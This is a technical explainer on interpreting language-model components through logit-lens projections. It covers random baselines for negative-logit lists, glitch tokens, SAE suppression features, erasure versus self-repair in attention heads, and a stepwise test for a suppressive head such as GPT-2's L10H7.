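Suppose a vector's scores behave like $V$ independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(-x)$ be the share of the curve more than $x$ standard deviations below the mean. The lowest score is equally likely to fall on either side of $-x\sigma$ when

$$\big(1-\Phi(-x)\big)^V = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad \Phi(-x) = \frac{\ln 2}{V}$$

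For GPT-2 this gives $x = 4.2$. The table shows typical values for three vocabularies, in standard deviations.

| Vocabulary | Lowest score | Tenth-lowest score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50,257 tokens | −4.19 | −3.55 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3, 128,256 tokens | −4.40 | −3.79 | 1.16 |
| Gemma, 256,000 tokens | −4.55 | −3.96 | 1.15 |

The ratio in the last column helps when a list gives scores without their standard deviation. If the lowest score is only about 1.2 times the tenth-lowest, the list looks like the ordinary tail of a bell curve.

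Real vocabularies differ from this baseline because some tokens have longer unembedding rows than others. If the entries of a random vector have standard deviation $\tau$, token $t$'s score has standard deviation $\tau\lVert u_t\rVert$. In GPT-2, a token whose row is three times the usual length would be in the bottom ten for about 12% of random vectors, compared with 0.02% for a typical token. The longer-row token would be in the top ten just as often as in the bottom ten.

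A shared theme is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reader decides in advance to look for years, which make up 0.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary. If tokens were independent, three or more years would appear in a random bottom ten about once in 25,000 lists. In practice it would happen more often, because years have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. A reader who chooses the theme after seeing the list is even more likely to find one, as Geva and colleagues' test with random vectors showed. A safer baseline is to project several thousand random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and count how many of their bottom lists look equally extreme or coherent.

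### Four features labelled as negation

Neuronpedia's page for an SAE feature shows ten tokens under "Positive Logits" and ten under "Negative Logits". According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the "Negative Logits" column lists the words with the lowest logits. The table compares four features whose labels all mention negation.

| Model and feature | Highest | Tenth-highest | Lowest | Second-lowest | Tenth-lowest |
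|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24, no. 8080 | 't (0.48) | 0.18 | een (−0.17) | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2B, layer 10, no. 120 | unwarran (1.62) | 1.40 | beginning-of-sequence token (−2.52) | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 2B, layer 10, no. 128 | disagre (1.13) | 0.93 | beginning-of-sequence token (−2.28) | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 31, no. 360 | necessarily (0.90) | 0.63 | Almost (0.59, no minus sign) | 0.58 | 0.47 |

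The sizes of these scores are not comparable between models. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses such scores only to describe the shape of a projection, partly because Gemma 2 compresses its final logits into a limited range. Differences in unembedding row length and feature activation size also affect the comparison. It is better to compare each score with the others from the same feature.

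In the Llama feature, the lowest score is 1.2 times the tenth-lowest, which is close to the random baseline. The bottom tokens are unrelated fragments such as "een", "gen" and "erman". If their scores are the tail of a bell curve centred on zero, its standard deviation is about 0.04, which puts "'t" about 12 standard deviations above the mean. The top list clearly shows that the feature raises the endings of words such as "don't", but the bottom list shows no sign of suppression.

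The two Gemma 2B features very strongly lower the logit of one token, the marker that opens every text. This token almost never has any probability in the middle of a text, so lowering its logit there has practically no effect on the prediction. Without the marker, the bottom list of feature 128 runs from −0.56 to −0.49, again much like a random tail, and contains name fragments and pieces of computer code.

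The top lists of these two features are also hard to interpret. They consist mostly of cut-off words, and five of the ten are the same in both: "unwarran", "pamph", "philanth", "disagre" and "maneu". Part of this overlap probably comes from the tokens themselves, since "pamph" has no connection with negation. Part might also arise because two features related to negation can have similar vectors, as "unwarran" and "disagre" begin with negative prefixes. If the same fragments also lead the lists of unrelated features in this SAE, they are weak evidence of a link to negation.

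The Gemma 3 feature has the most informative bottom list of the four, if the missing minus signs are a display error. Its "Negative Logits" column contains "almost" in four spellings and in French and Portuguese, "both" in three spellings, and the German "nicht". The values can't be correct as shown, because the ten lowest scores are between 0.47 and 0.59 and the ten highest between 0.63 and 0.90, which would put every other token in the vocabulary between 0.59 and 0.63.

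The software may have reversed the signs to find the lowest scores and then displayed them without reversing them back, which would explain why the column runs from 0.59 down to 0.47. But Neuronpedia doesn't explain the order, and it would be the same if the column mistakenly contained the 11th to 20th highest tokens. The words are mostly evidence for missing minus signs, since "almost" and "nicht" rarely follow "not", although "both" often does. Projecting the feature's vector again would show whether the minus signs are missing.

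### Tokens that reach the ends of many lists

Some tokens appear at the end of a ranking because of how training shaped their unembedding rows. At every position in the training text, the model lowers the logits of all the tokens that did not come next. If $h$ is the normalised residual stream and $\eta$ the learning rate, plain gradient descent changes the row of such a token by

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t - \eta\, p_t\, h$$

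Tokens that never come next receive only updates of this kind, so their rows all move away from the average $h$ and come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo (2024) use this similarity to find under-trained or "glitch" tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They note that the model can give all these tokens very negative logits by keeping one constant vector in the residual stream. A feature that happens to point partly along this vector will push them all towards the bottom of its ranking, and one that points the other way will push them towards the top.

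The detection method starts from a few tokens that the model has certainly never seen in training, such as placeholders reserved for later use. It averages their unembedding rows and ranks the other tokens by cosine distance from this average. If a model has a separate embedding matrix, Land and Bartolo instead look for tokens with unusually short input embeddings. They then take the most suspicious 2% and ask the model to repeat each token. If the model never gives the token a probability of at least 1%, they count it as confirmed.

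| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |

A test of nearly the whole vocabulary of one OLMo model confirmed 191 tokens, of which 175 were on the 2% shortlist. The shortlist may miss many more in Gemma 2B, where 62% of the candidates failed the repetition test. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts of confirmed tokens, so each model needs its own list of tokens to exclude.

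These tokens can distort a feature's statistics as well as its lists. Suppose a feature has no effect on any meaningful group of tokens, but places Gemma 2B's 3,161 confirmed tokens five standard deviations below the mean of a bell curve formed by the rest. The projection would have a skewness of −0.9 and an excess kurtosis of 3.2, which could be mistaken for mild suppression. A single outlier has much less influence. For feature 128, the beginning-of-sequence token lies roughly 18 standard deviations below the mean, but one token at that distance changes the skewness by only about −0.02.

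Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known glitch tokens by setting their scores to zero. Gurnee and colleagues use cosine similarities, which remove the effect of long rows but not of a shared direction, so they can't replace the exclusion list. The beginning-of-sequence token needs its own rule because a test based on input embeddings would classify it as well trained. It occurs in every training text, but only as an input. Researchers can exclude it and other control tokens by name.

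Token frequency can cause a related artefact. In the OLMo model, a token's distance from the unseen tokens correlated strongly with how often the token occurred in training, across the whole range of frequencies. A feature with a small component along this frequency-related direction will therefore tend to sort the vocabulary from common to rare, and its bottom list may contain rare tokens that have nothing else in common. A correlation with frequency isn't always an artefact, because this sorting is the function of token frequency neurons. To check a feature, one can fit its scores to the logarithm of token frequency, subtract the fitted part, and see whether the bottom list keeps its theme.

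Very common tokens may cause similar problems. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the leading singular directions of the output matrix in Qwen2.5-1.5B and finds that some correspond to clusters of ethically concerning words. It attributes these clusters to over-representation in the training data, but it infers this from large singular values, which don't directly measure how often the words occurred. Whatever the cause, a vector with a moderate component along one of these directions could move the whole cluster to the top or bottom of its token ranking.

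### Suppression features in GPT-2

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin looked at the whole distribution of token scores for features in GPT-2 Small's layer 8, instead of only the highest and lowest scores. They applied the statistics that Gurnee and colleagues had used for neurons and described four kinds of feature.

| Kind | Standard deviation | Skewness and kurtosis | Typical effect |
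|---|---|---|---|
| Local context | low | high kurtosis | raises a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets |
| Prediction | 0.03 to 0.07 | high skewness | raises a larger set, such as numbers or one form of verb |
| Partition | high | positive skewness, low kurtosis | separates tokens by an initial space or capital letter |
| Suppression | not specified | negative skewness, low kurtosis | lowers a large set of tokens |

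The suppression features differ from the suppression neurons of earlier sections, which have high kurtosis because they act on a small set of tokens. The features' low kurtosis and negative skewness suggest that they act on a much larger set. For example, lowering a quarter of the vocabulary by the same amount gives a skewness of −1.15 and an excess kurtosis of −0.67. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition features, and suggested that suppression features may be partition features that apply in more specific contexts.

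Even a genuine bottom-ten list can be uninformative. If a feature lowers 12,500 tokens by nearly the same amount, small accidental differences determine which ten come last. The same problem arises when a feature divides the vocabulary into two large groups. Bloom and Lin could not easily tell from feature 4467's dashboard what it does, but plotting all the scores showed that it favours tokens without an initial space. GPT-2 has 33,135 tokens that begin with a space, and a reader is unlikely to infer the rule from ten of them.

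Their solution was to test whole sets of tokens, using a method that biologists developed for sets of genes. The test goes down the ranking from top to bottom and keeps a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. With the usual step sizes, the sum after $k$ tokens is

$$R_k = \frac{\text{set tokens among the first } k}{n} - \frac{\text{other tokens among the first } k}{V-n}$$

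where $n$ is the size of the set. The enrichment score is the value of $R_k$ furthest from zero. If all 350 year tokens are at the top, the sum reaches +1 before it returns to zero. If they are all at the bottom, it first falls to −1. The test can therefore detect suppression of a set even when no single token stands out.

Bloom and Lin used sets such as 2,775 tokens in capitals, 1,873 verbs ending in "-ing" and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. Feature 5382 had the highest score of all, for the "-ing" verbs. The tokens it did not raise in that set included "Viking" and "String", which the software had wrongly labelled as verbs. Feature 89 seemed from its top list to raise tokens of two capital letters after a space, but the test showed that it raises capitalised tokens much more generally.

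The method finds only token sets that someone thought of in advance, and overlapping sets can give misleading results. For example, feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past tenses, which share many tokens. Bloom and Lin did not calculate p-values or correct for the number of tests, so the scores are better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

They ran the tests only on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, to make the plots manageable. This is a more serious problem for studying suppression, because it favours features that raise tokens and probably excluded most suppression features. They also did not count the features of each kind or set exact thresholds, and they studied only one layer in detail. Their results show that negatively skewed features exist in this SAE, but not how common they are or whether the tokens they lower form meaningful sets.

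### Newer sparse autoencoders

A later study of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), covers more layers and larger models but examines only the top of the ranking. Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its ten highest tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few of its hundred highest tokens. On average, 24.0% of features per layer were semantic in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last.

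The percentages depend on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer automatically pass each test. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and 50% if they always agreed. Moving the thresholds hardly changed the pattern across layers, so the pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

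They then set semantic features to zero on the texts that activated them most, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features of similar size. This is good evidence that a coherent top list with a few high scores predicts an effect on those tokens.

However, a feature that strongly suppresses years and leaves every other token nearly unchanged would probably fail all three tests, because its top ten tokens would be arbitrary. The roughly 75% of Gemma features that failed could include many such features or none. Reversing the sign of every projection and rerunning the tests would give a first estimate of how many there are. The ablation would then need to record whether removing a feature raises its bottom token's logit, since Liu and Deng report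 only the absolute size of the change.

### Are the two ends opposites?

Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", often occur in similar contexts and have similar unembedding rows, so a feature that promotes one may also promote the other instead of putting it at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the two rows have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. A feature that writes along the row for "hot" gives "hot" a score of 1 and "cold" a score of 0.5. In 768 dimensions, the scores of random rows of the same length would have a standard deviation of 0.036, so "cold" would be near the top of the ranking. To put the two words at opposite ends, the feature would have to write the difference between their rows, which gives +0.5 for "hot" and −0.5 for "cold".

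This happens in one of the features that Liu and Deng list for Gemma-2-9B. Its top ten tokens include "trusted" and "Trust" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", so the feature raises words for both trust and its opposite.

More often, the bottom-ranked tokens are unrelated words. Bloom and Lin describe GPT-2's feature 6649 as having a fairly typical distribution, with words from statistics at the top and no recognisable theme at the bottom. They report that features are rarely interpretable at both ends. One plausible exception is feature 2896, which raises the logits of "Mr" and many boys' names, while its ten lowest tokens are mostly related to women. It often activates on punctuation after "he" or "his", where a contrast between male and female words would help predict what follows. Its skewness isn't negative, so it would not appear in a search for negatively skewed features.

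The top-ranked and bottom-ranked tokens can both be meaningful without being opposites. If the minus signs are missing from the Gemma 3 feature, it raises "necessarily" and "terribly" and lowers "almost" and "both". "Almost" is not the opposite of "necessarily", but the contrast makes sense for a feature that activates on "not", because "not necessarily" is a much more common phrase than "not almost". The OPT neuron for "school" raises continuations of the word and lowers the word itself. In both cases, the text that activates the component explains how the two lists are related better than the words' meanings do.

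In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that reversing a direction changes its meaning systematically. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to describe an SAE feature when its decoder vector is added to the model's internal representations. They report that reversing the vector produced a corresponding shift in the description's meaning. But the fine-tuning used existing descriptions based on texts that activate each feature, so the training data included no correct descriptions of reversed vectors. Even for unreversed vectors, descriptions from the best version of the largest model agreed with the existing ones only 52% of the time on a broad sample of features.

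Describing the reversed vector also doesn't show whether a feature's bottom-ranked tokens are informative about that feature, because a feature with non-negative activations never writes its reversed vector. The reversed vector matters separately only if another feature points the opposite way, as in the pairs that Sun and colleagues found, and even those pairs didn't always have opposite meanings.

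## How can suppression be told from erasure and compensation?

A negative direct effect on "love" shows that a component lowers that token's logit, but not why. The component may be suppressing a prediction that earlier layers made from the text, or it may be erasing a vector that an earlier component wrote for some other purpose. Ablation doesn't always distinguish between these explanations, because later components often change their output when researchers remove an earlier one.

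### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. One component writes a vector, others use it, and a later one reads it and writes its negative. Direct logit attribution then gives the first component a large effect on some tokens' logits and the later one a large opposite effect, although the two effects nearly cancel.

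Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and 512 numbers in its residual stream. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ by the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If $a$ is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means the whole output is still there. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head L0H2 stayed at about 1 until the attention heads in layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote against L0H2's output. The median ratio of their combined output was −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written.

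Two heads could also write opposite vectors because a third component affects both, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* would not count as erasure. To test for a causal link, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the six heads' OV circuits and changed nothing else. This raised the ratio after the layer's attention heads from 0.12 to 0.91, so the six heads were responding to L0H2 itself.

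They then measured how this affects direct logit attribution. At every position in 30 samples, they compared L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the two most likely tokens with the contribution the six heads made to that difference in response to L0H2. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's contribution. The 61% can differ from the earlier 91% because a logit difference depends on only one direction in the vector.

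For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and according to direct logit attribution, head L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, its contribution hardly changed, so it favours "bottom" whatever the text is about. They found the same for three other prompts, whereas the same replacement strongly affected other heads with large contributions.

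Projecting the six erasing heads' outputs would probably show that they lower the logit of "bottom", which a reader could mistake for suppression of a prediction. Mean ablation of the direct effect should avoid this mistake here, because L0H2's contribution is nearly constant and subtracting its average leaves almost nothing. The experiment shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because it covers one head in one small model and the researchers chose tokens that the head's output favours.

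### Self-repair on the name task

Compensation is easiest to see in the name task, where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" and three name-mover heads copy that name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the gap between the logits of the correct name and the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

McDougall and colleagues measured which later heads made up for the loss. If $x_c$ is a head's contribution to the margin in the intact model and $y_c$ its contribution after the ablation, its share of the repair is

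$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

A head whose contribution changes from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as adding 1.0 to the repair, even though it still opposes the answer. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the repair. No new component has to activate for this to happen, because the negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary".

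Backup heads, a different type, contribute little while the name movers are in place and start copying the name once those are removed. McDougall and colleagues traced the difference to attention, using the weights that connect the name movers to the later heads.

| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | attends less and lowers the logit less |
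| Backup head | attends less to "Mary" | attends more and raises the logit |

Both changes increase the margin, but the sign of the head's contribution in the intact model shows which type of head caused the increase. The two types also seem to respond to different information. Removing the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding row for "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads.

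Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal. When they held these heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of what the heads had gained, so other components probably compensated in turn. The name "backup" may be misleading, because *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that these heads also copy names in ordinary text with no ablation, and that some do so in the name task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

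The amount of repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of the name mover L9H9 increased during fine-tuning on the name task. The paper hypothesizes that the number of backup heads grew.

Suppressive heads can also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered the logit of "love", the residual stream predicts "love" less strongly, so L11H10 attends to it less. Without L10H7, L11H10 suppresses more. To isolate this effect, McDougall and colleagues left L10H7's direct path to the logits intact and ablated only its effect on later components. L11H10 then suppressed tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed, and the loss rose. When they also left the path from L10H7 to L11H10 intact, the loss rose only about half as much, so this connection explains up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss, though it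 had little effect on the KL divergence.

### Self-repair in other models

*The Hydra Effect* found both kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They tracked the centred logit of the token that the intact model considered most likely. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised this logit more, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering it, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

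The balance shifted with depth, and after ablations at layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the token's logit less than before. These layers resemble the late suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the experiment removed whole attention layers and used only factual prompts. It also didn't show whether the MLP layers correct the model's confidence or remove information.

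A toy model from the same paper shows why ablation alone can't separate erasure from compensation. Suppose a component writes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. Under complete erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so $y$ is always 0. Under complete self-repair, $f$ is 0 while the first component works and $u$ after its removal, so $y$ is always $u$. In both cases, removing the first component doesn't change the output. But in the intact model, the token gets the first component's whole contribution under self-repair and none of it under erasure.

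*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The signs reverse for a suppressive head: if it contributes −2 and removing it raises the logit by only 1.2, the self-repair is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. The total effect then understates how much the head suppresses the token.

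Repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. If a head adds 0.5 to a token's logit and the repair is 0.7, removing the head raises the logit by 0.2. Someone who looked only at the total effect would wrongly conclude that the head suppresses the token.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If an ablation changes the divisor from $s$ to $s'$ and no later component responds, the change in the logit $\ell$ is

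$$\Delta\ell = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\ell + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, which makes $s'$ smaller than $s$ and enlarges all the remaining contributions. For example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $s/s'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The paper's rough estimate is that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

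A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, the neuron in the last MLP layer that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one after it. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair of the head was greatest. The paper suggests that they may be suppression neurons, each acting on its own set of tokens.

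### Compensation without a switch

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the opposition from backup components exists before an ablation, which only releases it, whereas researchers often describe these components as dormant until an ablation activates them. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer.

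Instead of removing the core neurons, they changed their activation in steps. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. They then measured the contribution $E$ of each later neuron or singular direction and fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

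A component that switches on only when the signal fails would produce a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these $\gamma$ was negative, meaning that they oppose the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The lines also predicted most of the variation at two intermediate values of $\lambda$ held out from fitting. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

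This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task, though other smooth curves would also fit the few measured points. It agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup response grows as they remove more name movers. But a negative slope doesn't identify suppression, because negative heads and backup heads both contribute more to the answer as the name movers weaken, so both can be counterweights.

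Token lists did not predict the directions' roles either. The researchers selected any direction with words about truth or falsity at the top or bottom of its ranking. One Llama neuron has "lie", "lies" and "lying" at the bottom, but it works slightly against the correct answer for both true and false statements.

The same scale shows how much the type of ablation matters. If a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -3$. This removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron well past its activation for "false". Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This figure may be so much lower than 30% because swapping the activations of one or two neurons changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head does.

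### Why searches for circuits miss negative components

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections meant to account for its behaviour on a task. Circuit searches often score each component by how much it helps the correct answer, which gives L10H7 a negative score in the name task.

If the name movers and other helpful components contribute +4 to the margin and the negative heads contribute −1.5, the full model's margin is 2.5. A circuit without the negative heads would have a margin of 4, or 160% of the full model's, so it would describe the model less accurately even though it does the task better.

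Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated such a search. Their algorithm works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a prompt that doesn't involve the task, and deletes the connection if the chosen measure of performance gets worse by less than a threshold. If the measure is the margin, cutting off a negative head improves it, so the algorithm deletes the connection, and the search found no negative name movers at any threshold. KL divergence gets worse with any change from the model's original predictions, even an improvement, but with this measure the search still found negative name movers only at a low threshold.

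Newer benchmarks such as *MIB* (2025) separate the two goals. *MIB* uses one score to measure a circuit's performance on the task, and builds the circuit for it from the components with the highest values. It uses a second score to measure the circuit's distance from the full model's behaviour, and builds that circuit from the components with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. On the second score, a circuit at 160% of the model's performance is as far off as one at 40%.

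Selecting by absolute value is also difficult because the signs can be unstable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2's name task had scores that changed sign across ten samples. A single negative score is therefore weak evidence of a negative component.

Backup heads cause a different problem, since a circuit that leaves them out will respond to ablations differently from the model. Gong and colleagues looked for them by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grows after the name movers are removed. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most to a circuit without backups roughly halved the gap between the circuit's response and the model's. This method would probably rank negative heads low, because their effect shrinks when there is less to suppress.

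### Testing a suspected suppressive head

The following procedure uses L10H7 and the prompt "All's fair in love and" as its example. Probabilities come from the five-token vocabulary used earlier.

1. Project the head's output at "and" onto the vocabulary, using the prompt's own normalisation scale, and subtract the mean. This rules out a shift that affects every token equally. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows how much this can matter when measuring ablations. In GPT-2, the change in a token's raw logit and the change in its margin typically had opposite signs in 39% of cases.

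2. Settle the sign from data. The projection of L10H7's actual output already has the right sign. For a gated neuron, one has to record the activation on many texts and multiply it by the output vector. This rules out a bottom list that the component in fact promotes.

3. Compare both ends of the ranking with those of random vectors that have the same mean and covariance as real outputs. "Love" should be further below the mean than the lowest tokens of nearly all the random vectors, and the top tokens should be unremarkable. This rules out the ordinary tail of a bell curve, as well as glitch tokens that reach the end of many lists.

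4. Find out when the component is active, using a broad sample of text as well as its strongest activations. L10H7 attends to "love" where earlier layers already predict "love", so the token has probability to lose, whereas the OPT neuron for "weather" lowers a token that is already unlikely. This step rules out components that lower only tokens with almost no probability, and it gives a first hint of what triggers the write.

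5. Mean-ablate the direct path to the logits and check that the listed tokens gain probability. If L10H7 contributes −2.0 to the logit of "love" here and −0.3 on average, the ablation should raise "love" from 0.14 to 0.47. A comparison set of tokens with similar starting probabilities should not gain. This rules out a write that is the same on every text. Then repeat the ablation and let later components respond. If the rise is smaller, something such as L11H10 is covering for the head. If the logit moves the other way, later components are overcompensating.

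6. Run the second ablation again with the normalisation scale held at its original value. If removing a component reduced $s$ by 10%, "war" would rise from 0.62 to 0.67 even if the component had never written anything against "war". Holding the scale fixed rules out this kind of gain.

7. Remove the earlier component that raises the token, first letting the suspected head respond and then holding the head at its original output. This tests whether the head is reacting to that component.

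To illustrate the last step, suppose an earlier head, the writer, adds 2 to the logit of "love" and a later head lowers it. The table shows the sum of their contributions in each run.

| | Later head erases 90% | Later head cancels 40% | Later head ignores the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Later head removed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Writer removed, later head responds | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
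| Writer removed, later head held fixed | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Removing only the later head gives the same result in all three columns, so even an erasing head passes the test in step 5. The last two rows differ only if the later head responds to the writer. L10H7 does respond, since it suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers are removed. It is one of the heads that cancel part of an earlier write, which differs from nearly complete erasure only in degree.

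L10H7 and the erasing heads in GELU-4L cancel different kinds of output. To check which kind is being cancelled, one can run the head that produced it on an unrelated text, as Janiak and colleagues did. L0H2 still favoured "bottom" whatever the text, so the heads that cancelled its output were not opposing a prediction. By contrast, a head that copies "love" from the context should stop raising that token's logit when the text no longer contains it.
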